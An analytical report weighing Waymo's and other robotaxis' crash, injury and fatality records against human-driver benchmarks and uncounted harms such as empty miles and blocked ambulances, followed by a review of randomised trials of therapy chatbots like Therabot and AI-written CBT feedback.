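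Waymo's larger dataset shows steep falls in crashes with both pedestrians and cyclists, but the cyclist result depends heavily on the benchmark. Waymo's benchmark has nearly five times as many cyclist crashes per mile as the IIHS human data, probably because it gives more weight to central districts where many people cycle. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have had about 14 crashes with cyclists over 271.3 million miles, instead of the 65 expected from Waymo's benchmark. Waymo's nine would then be a modest improvement that could be due to chance, though there is no good evidence that cyclists are less safe around these cars. For pedestrians, the IIHS rate gives about 23 crashes against Waymo's seven, so there is good evidence with either benchmark that pedestrians are safer.

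People in other cars benefit less than people in the Waymo. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo were 95% rarer than the human benchmark. Crashes that set off airbags only in other vehicles were less than half as common, at roughly 0.24 per million miles against 0.55 for human drivers. These rates come from subtracting the first group from all airbag crashes.

One would most expect harm to shift to other drivers in rear-end crashes, because a cautious car that brakes suddenly may get hit from behind. In the IIHS data, Waymos ran into the car ahead twice, which is 91% below the human rate. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymos 13 times, which is 40% below the human rate, though the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crashes across all US operators, which doesn't require mileage data. In the more serious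 rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them, compared with a one-to-one ratio for human drivers.

Waymo's latest figures suggest that its cars get hit from behind about as often as other cars do. In a two-car rear-end crash between human drivers, one car hits the other, so a car would be the one hit in about 85 of its 169 expected rear-end crashes. That is close to Waymo's total of 88, if another vehicle did the hitting in nearly all of them. The improvement in rear-end crashes would then come almost entirely from Waymos rarely hitting the vehicle ahead.

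Many of these crashes had little to do with how the Waymo behaved. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which someone was hurt or an airbag went off. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo had stopped at a stop sign or traffic light. Only one crash involved a moving Waymo hitting someone in circumstances where it might plausibly share the blame. In January 2026, a Waymo with nobody aboard struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

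The review does identify a new failure mode, stopping in the wrong place. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near San Francisco that it wasn't equipped to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. A little over two minutes later, an SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo's comparison would exclude this crash because nothing touched the Waymo. The human benchmark has the same exclusion, but people rarely stop in a freeway lane because they have reached the edge of the area they can drive in.

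### How many miles it takes to show fewer deaths

The evidence on deaths is much weaker, because deaths are rare. Suppose human drivers have r deaths per mile and a driverless fleet has the same rate. The chance that the fleet drives M miles without a death is e^(−rM), which falls to 5% when rM is about 3. A fleet with no deaths must therefore drive about 3/r miles to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers.

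In *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026), the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices, reports more than 36,000 US road deaths a year. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so the death rate, r, is about 1.1 per 100 million miles, and 3/r is about 267 million miles. Waymo had passed that distance by June 2026.

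But people have died in crashes involving its cars. The website Humanoid Liability lists a fatal crash in San Francisco in January 2025, the first involving a driverless car with nobody aboard. Boing Boing (2025) reports another in Tempe, Arizona, that September. A motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and a second vehicle then ran over the motorcyclist and drove off. In August 2026, after the period covered by Waymo's latest data, a driver in Dallas hit a man crossing the street and pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way, according to FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*.

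The Waymo does not appear to have started the collision in Tempe or Dallas. Both still belong in the count, because the human figures include every car in a fatal crash, whoever was at fault. Each death raises the number of miles needed:

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed at the US death rate | Miles needed at the IIHS human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 267 million | 136 million |
| 2 | 560 million | 286 million |
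| 3 | 689 million | 352 million |

The last column uses the human rate from IIHS, which found 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles of driving, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is the better comparison because it covers Waymo's cities, leaves out freeways and counts cars in fatal crashes rather than deaths. Waymo's cars are probably in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. However, with two fatal crashes by June 2026, Waymo would need 286 million miles to show this with 95% confidence, and it has driven 271.3 million. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to test deaths separately.

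Data on serious injuries provide indirect support. Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, while the benchmark predicts about 58. Because that count includes fatal crashes, few are likely to be missing from the list above. Researchers have also simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran these simulations itself, and they can test only the kinds of fatal crash that human drivers already have.

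### Doubts about the comparison

Waymo pools the miles driven by every version of its software, so the average partly reflects versions no longer in use. However, the newest versions account for most of the miles, and the results have been stable. In June, Waymo (2026) reported 82% fewer injury crashes over 220 million miles, and the figure was the same after another 50 million. These results still can't rule out a flaw in a future update.

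Easy roads could also explain some of the gap. Both comparisons leave out freeways, but Teoh and colleagues had no mileage by speed limit or time of day, so they could not match conditions exactly. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and slow streets probably make injuries less likely. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, so its cars may do more of their driving at night, when crash rates are generally higher. None of these cities gets much snow, so the results are weak evidence about winter driving in Minneapolis.

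Driverless cars also sometimes have no one inside to hurt, which affects injury figures more than overall crash rates. About half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes were empty. Jang found that someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes and 66% of comparable human ones, and that empty cars accounted for about 42% of that gap. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set them off have fallen by 82% too.

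Measuring how much harm driverless cars remove means comparing them with whoever would otherwise have driven. Some of those people would have been drunk or looking at their phones, so the human average should include such drivers, even though some people object that this sets the bar too low. A careful driver would also need to crash 68% less than average to match the IIHS figure for Waymo. Better cars don't explain much of the difference either. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that used recent human-driven cars with modern safety technology as one benchmark. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than those cars.

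A driverless taxi passenger might not otherwise have travelled by car. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* argues that cities should invest in public transport instead, citing an estimate that drivers are killed at 10 times the rate of transit riders. If each Waymo mile replaces one human-driven mile, the relocation ratio is about 0.32 for crashes and 0.19 for injury crashes. The ratio for crashes would reach 1 if Waymo drove about 3.2 miles for every human-driven mile it replaced. Although nearly half of Waymo's miles are driven without passengers, the ratio probably stays below 1 when passengers would otherwise have driven or taken a cab. If they would have taken the bus, the trip replaces almost no human driving, so any crash is an additional one.

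City totals can't yet show which effect is larger. Streetsblog NYC (2026) reports that traffic injuries in San Francisco barely changed between 2023 and 2025, from 2,896 to 2,907, and that pedestrian deaths in Phoenix rose from 80 in 2019 to 109 in 2023. But Waymo drove only about one in every 3,700 miles driven in the Phoenix area in 2023, too few to change the total number of deaths much.

Much of this research comes from Waymo, which sells the rides. The IIHS study is a valuable outside check, since insurers lose money if they misjudge who crashes. Still, it relies on Waymo for the mileage and on the companies' own accounts of each crash, and two of its three authors had earlier helped Waymo's researchers write a checklist for such studies. Jang's results show how a company's wording could matter. Jang used a language model to classify the written accounts and checked the results against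 the separately recorded points of contact. Those records showed that the automated car hit the other party in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of them that way from the companies' descriptions. The IIHS researchers may have interpreted the accounts more critically. Their main result also depends less on blame, because it counts every reportable crash regardless of who hit whom.

### Robotaxis without a known crash rate

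All of this evidence concerns Waymo. Other robotaxi companies use different software, sensors and rules about where to drive, so one company's good record is not evidence about another's safety.

The IIHS data contain hints of differences between companies. The researchers judged 35% of Cruise's crashes serious enough to report, against 18% of Waymo's. They also thought the Cruise car was, or may have been, the main cause in 22% of its reportable driverless crashes, against 16% for Waymo. Some of the gap may reflect where and when Cruise operated. It drove mostly in San Francisco in 2023, and stopped driverless service that year after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Without Cruise's mileage, no one can tell whether it crashed more often than Waymo or human drivers.

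In China, the robotaxi service Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had driven over 118 million driverless miles. According to Understanding AI, the Chinese government publishes no crash data, and the researcher Steven Shladover says that censors remove posts about problems with robotaxis. In early April, Apollo Go cars all over Wuhan stopped at about the same time, in what looks like a correlated failure. Some stopped on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

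Tesla's record was especially hard to assess in 2026. In July the company said that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Over that distance, drivers with the average human crash rate in the IIHS study would have had only one or two police-reported crashes, and probably no more than one with an injury, so an average human driver could easily have had the same record. The same month, Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that Tesla had filed four more crash reports with NHTSA, one for a collision involving a remote operator.

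Tesla then launched a service with its Cybercab. By mid-November, these cars had been in eight crashes in about two months, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the newsletter writer Motorhead (2026) argues from federal data that crashes involving Tesla's robotaxis are increasing faster than the miles they drive. NHTSA is also considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice that opened the case in October, estimates that the petition covers 1,000 vehicles and lists no crashes connected with the complaint.

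Outsiders can't easily tell how serious Tesla's crashes were, because the company blacked out the descriptions in its reports until at least March 2026. The number of crashes is also hard to interpret without the mileage. If all eight Cybercab crashes were bad enough for a person to report, and they happened over about two million miles, their rate would match the human average in the IIHS study. Over half a million miles, the rate would be four times as high.

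## Harms of driverless cars that crash rates leave out

California requires robotaxi companies to report their mileage, including empty miles. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, analysed Waymo's reports from August 2023, when its full commercial service began, to the end of 2025. The reports cover 13.8 million trips and 86.3 million miles, and about 46% of those miles were driven without a passenger. The empty share fell from 64% in the first month to between 43 and 45% in mid-2025 and then stopped falling.

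Comparing crash rates per mile treats the miles a robotaxi drives without a passenger as if each one replaced a mile of human driving. But if 56% of a robotaxi's miles carry a passenger, a five-mile ride takes about nine miles of driving, compared with five for someone who makes the same trip in their own car.

### Crashes per mile with a passenger

Dividing a crash rate by the share of miles driven with a passenger corrects for empty miles. The IIHS rate for Waymo, 1.28 crashes per million miles, becomes about 2.29 per million miles with a passenger (1.28 ÷ 0.56). Human ride-hailing needs the same correction, because Uber and Lyft drivers also drive without passengers. Abdelhalim cites an estimate that over 40% of their miles are empty. New York figures in Streetsblog's *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo’ Traffic* work out to about 33%.

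| What the Waymo ride replaces | Human crashes per million miles with a passenger | Waymo's rate, all crashes | Waymo's rate, injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private car | 4.06 | 44% lower | 66% lower |
| Ride-hailing, 33% empty | 6.05 | 62% lower | 77% lower |
| Ride-hailing, 40% empty | 6.77 | 66% lower | 80% lower |

Waymo keeps nearly all of its 68% advantage when compared with an Uber, but loses about a third of it when compared with a private car.

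The table assumes that empty miles are as risky as occupied ones and that ride-hailing drivers crash as often as the average driver. It also applies California's 2025 share of empty miles to the IIHS data, which end in 2024 and come mostly from Phoenix. That probably makes Waymo look better than it should, because its Californian cars drove empty more often in earlier years. On the other hand, the table counts every private mile as useful, even though a parent's drive home alone after dropping a child at school is much like an empty trip.

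Waymo told Streetsblog that its empty driving in California is "decreasing over time". Abdelhalim found that it did decrease per trip, from about 5.1 miles in August 2023 to 2.8 at the end of 2025. But as a share of all miles, empty driving was back up to 47.9% in the third quarter of 2026. At that level, Waymo's advantage over a private car would be about 39%.

### What the passenger would have done instead

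Many passengers would not otherwise have gone by car. In *Correlates of Modal Substitution and Induced Travel of Ridehailing in California*, Giller, Young and Circella (2024) used surveys from 2018 and 2019 to study how ride-hailing users in three metropolitan regions would otherwise have travelled. Over half of the trips replaced public transport, walking, cycling or carpooling, or created new miles of driving. Public transport was the most common alternative, and people would not have made 5.8% of the trips without ride-hailing.

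Those surveys predate commercial robotaxis, and Waymo's passengers may behave differently. In its Californian records, passengers rode about 3.4 miles on average. Giller and colleagues found that longer trips were less likely to replace walking, cycling or transit, so rides this short may replace some of those trips. Waymo's rides have been getting longer since mid-2025, though, as the service has spread into the suburbs.

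Replacing a bus ride with a robotaxi ride can add risk even when the robotaxi is much safer than a human driver, because the bus still runs, with the same chance of crashing, and the street gains a car. A million average Waymo rides in California cover about 6.3 million miles. At the IIHS rates, that means about eight reportable crashes, roughly two of them with an injury. The risk per ride is small, but if the passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, the rides prevent almost no harm to offset it.

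Waymo reduces total crashes only if enough of its passengers would otherwise have used private cars. Suppose the rest would have used alternatives that add no crashes. Reportable crashes then fall only if more than 56% of passengers (2.29 ÷ 4.06) come from private cars, while injury crashes fall if more than 34% do. If exactly half did, Waymo would slightly increase reportable crashes and cut injury crashes by about a third. These estimates somewhat overstate Waymo's harm, since cars do hit people who walk and cycle, and some passengers would have taken an Uber.

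New trips can bring benefits as well as harms. *Regulating Robotaxis*, a law review article, warns that cheaper travel may encourage sprawl and more driving, but it also predicts that robotaxis will help some people who can't drive because of a disability or a low income. The extra miles are probably worth it when they get someone to a hospital appointment they would otherwise have missed.

Extra miles also slow everyone else down. Streetsblog describes a study by a Hunter College research programme and Open Plans, which shares a parent company with Streetsblog. The study estimates that a robotaxi operating as Waymo's do in California would drive 14.8% further than a New York Uber or Lyft to provide the same passenger miles. The gap could be wider in practice, because Waymos in California are parked for about 58% of their time without passengers, and New York has fewer free spaces.

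### Driving into construction zones

Crash counts leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. In April and May 2026, Waymos drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. One passenger described the car going through cones, swerving around trucks and speeding away from the police, in a post included in Barmann (2026), *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May. In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. It began to return to the freeways in late July.

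The update did not solve the problem. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* that three Waymos entered an active construction closure near Burlingame on 5 November. Another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways. A DMV spokesperson told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the company's driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering zones where construction workers were present. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets but kept testing there with specialists behind the wheel. Waymo said the latest incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

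These incidents have caused no harm so far, but we can't infer much about the risk from that. A car that drives into a closed lane at freeway speed could kill several workers at once, and nobody knows how many harmless incursions to expect for each deadly one. Waymo's good crash record doesn't help much in estimating this risk because the comparisons with human drivers leave out freeways.

The repeat also weakens one of the better arguments for driverless fleets, that a company can correct a flaw in every car with a single update. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman asks why Waymo did not treat its earlier fixes as recalls from the start, and whether other incidents led to fixes that the public never heard about. Arizona legislators proposed making companies report near misses, but the bill failed.

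### Ambulances and school buses

In July 2026 NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The regulator rejected the defence that such scenes are rare "edge cases".

It is hard to tell how much harm these delays have caused. When a Waymo blocked paramedics on their way to a mass shooting in Austin, an official said the crews resolved the problem quickly "without a significant impact to patient care", according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026). Waymo also issued a software recall in December 2025, after a federal investigation into its cars illegally passing school buses. Such passes usually harm no one, but they are illegal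 because children step out from behind the bus.

Human drivers also get in the way of ambulances fairly often, according to two emergency doctors interviewed for Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?*, an older article that also covers Cruise. The article had no comparable statistics for human drivers, so we can't tell how many more obstructions robotaxis cause than human drivers would, although human drivers rarely freeze for minutes at a time.

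### The power cut and the people behind the cars

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to about 30% of San Francisco. More than 1,500 Waymos stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's account of a later hearing. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car by hand. Waymos delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation.

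This was a correlated failure, but it may have been due more to staffing than to a software flaw. So many cars sent help requests to remote staff that responses slowed, both to the cars and on the hotline for first responders. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure", and that Waymo should have suspended the service sooner.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Staff answer questions from the cars but don't steer them, and the software can accept or reject the answers. That ratio may be plenty on an ordinary day, but with 1,500 cars stalled, each person would have had about 21 to deal with.

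Remote staff can also introduce mistakes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters to seven companies, describes a federal finding that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Half of Waymo's remote staff work overseas and need only a local driving licence. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff step in. California's figure of about 4 assisted stops per 100 Waymo rides has since partly filled that gap. Markey (2026) accepts in a letter to NHTSA that remote staff are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup.

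Waymo apologised for the blackout and said it had adjusted its software, trained its hotline staff further and set up a system for prioritising problems. But it would not tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic, or how many remote operators it had relative to the size of its fleet. California has adopted rules that require companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds and let them order a fleet out of an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A large crowd can still overwhelm the cars. After San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026, Waymos blocked intersections and some people were stuck behind them for over three hours, Entrepreneur reports.

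### Workers in the car and out of it

*Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports that sudden braking in Waymo and Zoox cars has injured test drivers, whose job is to make the cars safe for everyone else, and that some needed months off work. Crash-rate comparisons with human drivers can miss these injuries, because a car that brakes hard without hitting anything has not crashed.

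Other drivers lose work. Besides the drop in Los Angeles drivers' hours and earnings, Landymore (2026) reports in *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* that a union in Atlanta says Waymo is pushing down pay for Uber and Lyft drivers. A union's complaint is weak evidence that Waymo is the cause, and Waymo is still small. It had about 3,500 vehicles when it told Streetsblog that New York City alone has more than 100,000 for-hire drivers. Waymo now gives over half a million rides a week. If a full-time driver gives 80 rides a week, which is a guess, and every Waymo passenger would otherwise have hailed a driver, that is the work of about 6,000 drivers.

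Waymo prevents the most crashes when its rides replace Uber rides, which is also when Uber drivers lose the most work. If its rides mainly replace bus trips, Uber drivers keep their customers, but most of the safety benefit disappears.

### How much of the benefit could these harms cancel?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had been in about 183 injury crashes, 841 fewer than Waymo's benchmark predicts if every mile they drove replaced a mile driven by a human. The next table changes that assumption. It assumes that 56% of miles in every city carried a passenger, and that passengers who would otherwise have taken a bus, walked or cancelled the trip would have had no crashes.

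| What passengers would have done | Injury crashes expected without Waymo | Injury crashes prevented | Serious-injury crashes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human-driven mile per Waymo mile | 1,024 | 841 | 55 |
| All by ride-hailing, 40% empty | 956 | 773 | 51 |
| All by private car | 573 | 390 | 29 |
| Half by private car, half by bus, on foot or not at all | 287 | 104 | 13 |

The choice of baseline alone can remove almost nine-tenths of the benefit. It matters far more than anything known so far about construction zones or ambulances, and it gets much less attention.

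Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that documented hundreds of incidents, including Waymo cars driving into floodwater and failing to yield to pedestrians. Waymo replied that these are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides, and that it has cut the emergency calls it makes about passengers by more than half. Few of the incidents Maxwell describes hurt anyone, though one cyclist is suing over brain and spinal injuries after colliding with Waymos that were blocking a bike lane.

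Delays and other uncounted failures would need to have caused about 55 serious injuries to cancel the benefit in the top row, far more than the published incidents show. In the bottom row, 13 would be enough. That is harder to rule out because crash data don't include patients who get worse while an ambulance waits behind a robotaxi. Both estimates also cover a period without a major disaster. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of hundreds of robotaxis freezing during an earthquake, flood or fire, and San Francisco will eventually have a major earthquake.

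## Therapy chatbots in randomised trials and simulated crises

Most of a robotaxi's benefit depends on how its passengers would otherwise have travelled. A therapy chatbot's benefit similarly depends on what help its users would otherwise have had, which is often none. A chatbot can more easily do some good when the alternative is no help, but a good result may then not show whether it could replace a therapist.

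### Care without a chatbot

About 48% of Americans who need mental health care receive it, according to research cited in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025). Many of those who receive care get too little. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, 2026) cites estimates that 23% of people with depression in high-income countries receive minimally adequate treatment, compared with 8% in poorer countries. Waiting times average more than three months.

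People go without treatment partly because there are too few therapists. Kuta also lists people who don't think they need treatment, want to handle their problems alone or feel too busy. A chatbot might reach some of them, since people disclose more sadness when they believe they are talking to a computer.

It is harder to say how often human therapy does harm. In *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026), patients answered a questionnaire about 20 possible negative effects of treatment. Those who got written feedback from a human therapist reported an average of 3.7. Across the trial, 47% of those who answered had felt more anxious and 44% said old, painful memories had resurfaced. But the treatment asks people to face situations they fear, so some distress is expected and doesn't mean they ended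 up worse off. Treatment can also fail, and up to 40% of people with social anxiety disorder still have it after the best treatment available.

Therapists can be prejudiced too. Moore and colleagues cite evidence that racial bias has led to over-diagnosis in some groups, and that therapists who look down on mentally ill people give worse care. None of these figures shows how often therapists seriously mistreat patients, for example by exploiting them, so we can't calculate how much harm a chatbot removes by replacing a bad therapist. The trials instead measure how much a chatbot relieves illness.

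### Therabot against a waiting list

Researchers at Dartmouth College have been developing the chatbot Therabot since 2019. They trained it on dialogues that experts wrote in the style of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Their trial, published in *NEJM AI* in March 2025, was the first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot that writes its own replies instead of following a script.

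The researchers recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot straight away and the other 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports that, compared with the start of the trial, Therabot users' symptoms fell by 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety, and their concerns about weight and body image fell by 19%. People tend to sign up for a trial when they feel especially bad, so many would have improved anyway. The National Elf Service's review of the trial, *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, shows that people on the waiting list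 also improved. The scores below come from the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27.

| Average change in depression score | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After four weeks | −6.13 | −2.63 | 3.50 |
| After eight weeks | −7.93 | −4.22 | 3.71 |

By the eighth week, the waiting-list group had improved by just over half as much as the Therabot group. This leaves about 3.7 points of improvement that can be credited to Therabot, or roughly a quarter of the starting score. That is slightly more than the 3.3 points that Kuta gives as the smallest clinically meaningful change, but less than the 5 points that Therabot's researchers use.

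For the other two conditions, the review gives effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores. A d of 0.8 is large by a common rule of thumb. After four weeks, d was 0.84 for anxiety and 0.82 for weight concerns. After eight weeks, it was 0.79 and 0.63, but the confidence interval for weight concerns ran from 0.07 (almost no effect) to 1.18 (a very large one).

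Everyone in the trial knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms, so participants' hopes for the chatbot may have improved their scores. About 27% were also getting other treatment. Nearly 60% had a university degree, well above the share among American adults.

### The staff behind Therabot

Staff read Therabot's messages after it had sent them and contacted the user if something was wrong. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* reports that they stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. The trial had excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, as Moore and colleagues point out.

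The 106 users sent about 260 messages each, and staff corrected 13 replies, or roughly one for every 2,000 messages. But at the same rate per person, a million users would receive more than 120,000 inappropriate replies and raise about 140,000 safety concerns in eight weeks. Without staff, users would have to deal with all of these on their own.

The trial therefore tested a chatbot together with a clinical team. Its first author, Michael Heinz, told Dartmouth that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health". Dartmouth's July 2026 update, *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial*, repeats the warning that such systems can become dangerous in a crisis unless clinicians oversee them.

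### What a waiting list can't show

A trial with a waiting-list control compares a chatbot with no treatment. This comparison suits the many people who would otherwise get no care, but not those who would otherwise see a therapist. Even for the first group, it may slightly overstate the chatbot's benefit, because people on a waiting list know that help is coming and may put off looking for it elsewhere.

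The Swedish trial by Hlynsson and colleagues illustrates how easily a treatment can outperform a waiting list. It enrolled 263 adults with social anxiety disorder. Four groups took a nine-week online CBT course with written feedback on their exercises, a fifth took the course without feedback, and a sixth waited. At the end, the people who had taken the course scored 13.6 points lower on a 68-point anxiety scale than those on the waiting list, an effect (d = 1.23) larger than Therabot's on anxiety.

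But people who worked through the course alone did about as well as those who got feedback, with average scores of 24.4 and 26.2. Only 20 of the 44 people in the self-help group gave a final score, so the trial may have missed a moderate benefit from feedback. Still, if the researchers had compared the self-help course only with the waiting list, the result would have been as impressive as any chatbot's, and few people would conclude from it that reading materials can replace a therapist.

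A stricter test gives the comparison group something useful to do. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 540 American adults to either a chatbot app or a digital workbook with the same CBT exercises. Limbic, the London company behind the app, employed several of the researchers. Over six weeks, app users opened their materials 2.4 times as often as workbook users and spent 3.8 times as long on them. Yet anxiety and depression fell by similar amounts in both groups, and adverse events were about equally common.

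Limbic stood to gain from a better result, which makes this one more believable. Anxiety also fell more among people who chose the app's guided sessions, but they may have been more motivated, so this finding is mainly a reason to run another trial.

*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression symptoms*, a meta-analysis from November 2026, combines trials of several such chatbots. Ten studies with 1,301 participants showed a moderate effect on depression (d = 0.40), though their results varied considerably. Eight studies with 1,161 participants showed essentially no effect on anxiety (d = 0.03). Therabot's large effect on anxiety is therefore unusual. Therabot could be a better chatbot, or its effect could look larger because it was compared with a waiting list.

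### A therapy chatbot against ChatGPT

Most people who confide in a chatbot use a general one. Kuta compared ChatGPT with ChatMind, an app that leads people through structured sessions on finding solutions to their problems. Of 147 adults, 44 used ChatMind, 60 talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and 43 used neither. The chatbot groups were meant to have nine sessions in three weeks.

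Depression scores fell by 2.7 points more with ChatMind than with no chatbot, and by 2.5 points more with ChatGPT. Both differences were statistically significant but smaller than the 3.3 points that Kuta treats as clinically important. The two chatbots did not differ significantly on any outcome, and neither clearly improved anxiety or well-being.

The trial was too small to show that the therapeutic design adds nothing. For depression, the confidence interval for the difference between the chatbots runs from a d of 0.46 in ChatMind's favour to 0.39 in ChatGPT's. Over a third of the participants did not complete the final questionnaire, and only 39% of the ChatMind group did all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. ChatMind users needed a promotional code to get in, which probably discouraged some of them.

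Kuta also excluded anyone in treatment for a psychiatric condition and recruited partly through a wellness app whose parent company owns ChatMind. The results therefore apply better to people having a hard few months than to people with a severe illness.

### Chatbots against human professionals

*Comparison of an AI Chatbot With a Nurse Hotline in Reducing Anxiety and Depression Levels* describes an early attempt at a direct comparison with humans. In Hong Kong in 2022 and 2023, researchers randomly assigned 124 people to a chatbot or a telephone line staffed by nurses. The chatbot users' average depression score fell from 5.1 to 3.7. However, all 62 people in the chatbot group completed both questionnaires, while only 41 of the 62 in the hotline group did, so the remaining groups may not have been alike. A starting score of about 5 is also mild, which left little room for either service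 to help.

The recent Swedish trial is a better test. A language model (an older OpenAI model at first, then GPT-5.1) wrote the feedback for two of the groups that received it, and human therapists wrote it for the other two. The researchers also misled half of the participants about who was writing, to separate the effect of the feedback from that of participants' expectations. Beforehand, 74% of the people screened had rated human feedback as more credible than AI feedback. Neither the real author nor the supposed one made a detectable difference to symptoms.

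The researchers had planned a non-inferiority test, in which AI feedback would pass if they could rule out its being more than 3.32 points worse on the anxiety scale. The human groups scored 1.15 points better, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 3.62 points in the AI's favour to 5.91 points in the humans'. Because 5.91 is more than 3.32, the AI feedback did not pass, but it did not clearly fail either. The researchers estimated a probability of about 79% that the two are practically equivalent, 17% that the AI is meaningfully worse, and 4% that it is meaningfully better. They had planned to enrol 480 people but stopped early, which is largely why the result is so uncertain.

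A larger trial would not remove every doubt. If feedback from anyone adds little to this course, participants would do about equally well whether a human or an AI wrote it. Ten of the 13 human therapists were also students in their last term of clinical training, so the results may not apply to more experienced therapists.

This trial also included oversight. A psychologist checked each AI message before it was sent and changed none of them. That is encouraging for newer models, at least when they comment on homework for patients without a significant suicide risk. Patients who received AI feedback reported an average of 4.4 negative effects, compared with 3.7 for those who received human feedback, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

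Limbic makes the much stronger claim that language models with its extra software scored higher than licensed therapists on CBT skill. In *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues had 227 people take part in live therapy sessions. Each person talked to an ordinary language model, the same kind of model with Limbic's software, or a licensed CBT therapist. 22 clinicians rated the transcripts on a standard scale of CBT skill without knowing which came from whom. By the company's account, the models with its software also scored 43% higher than the ordinary models.

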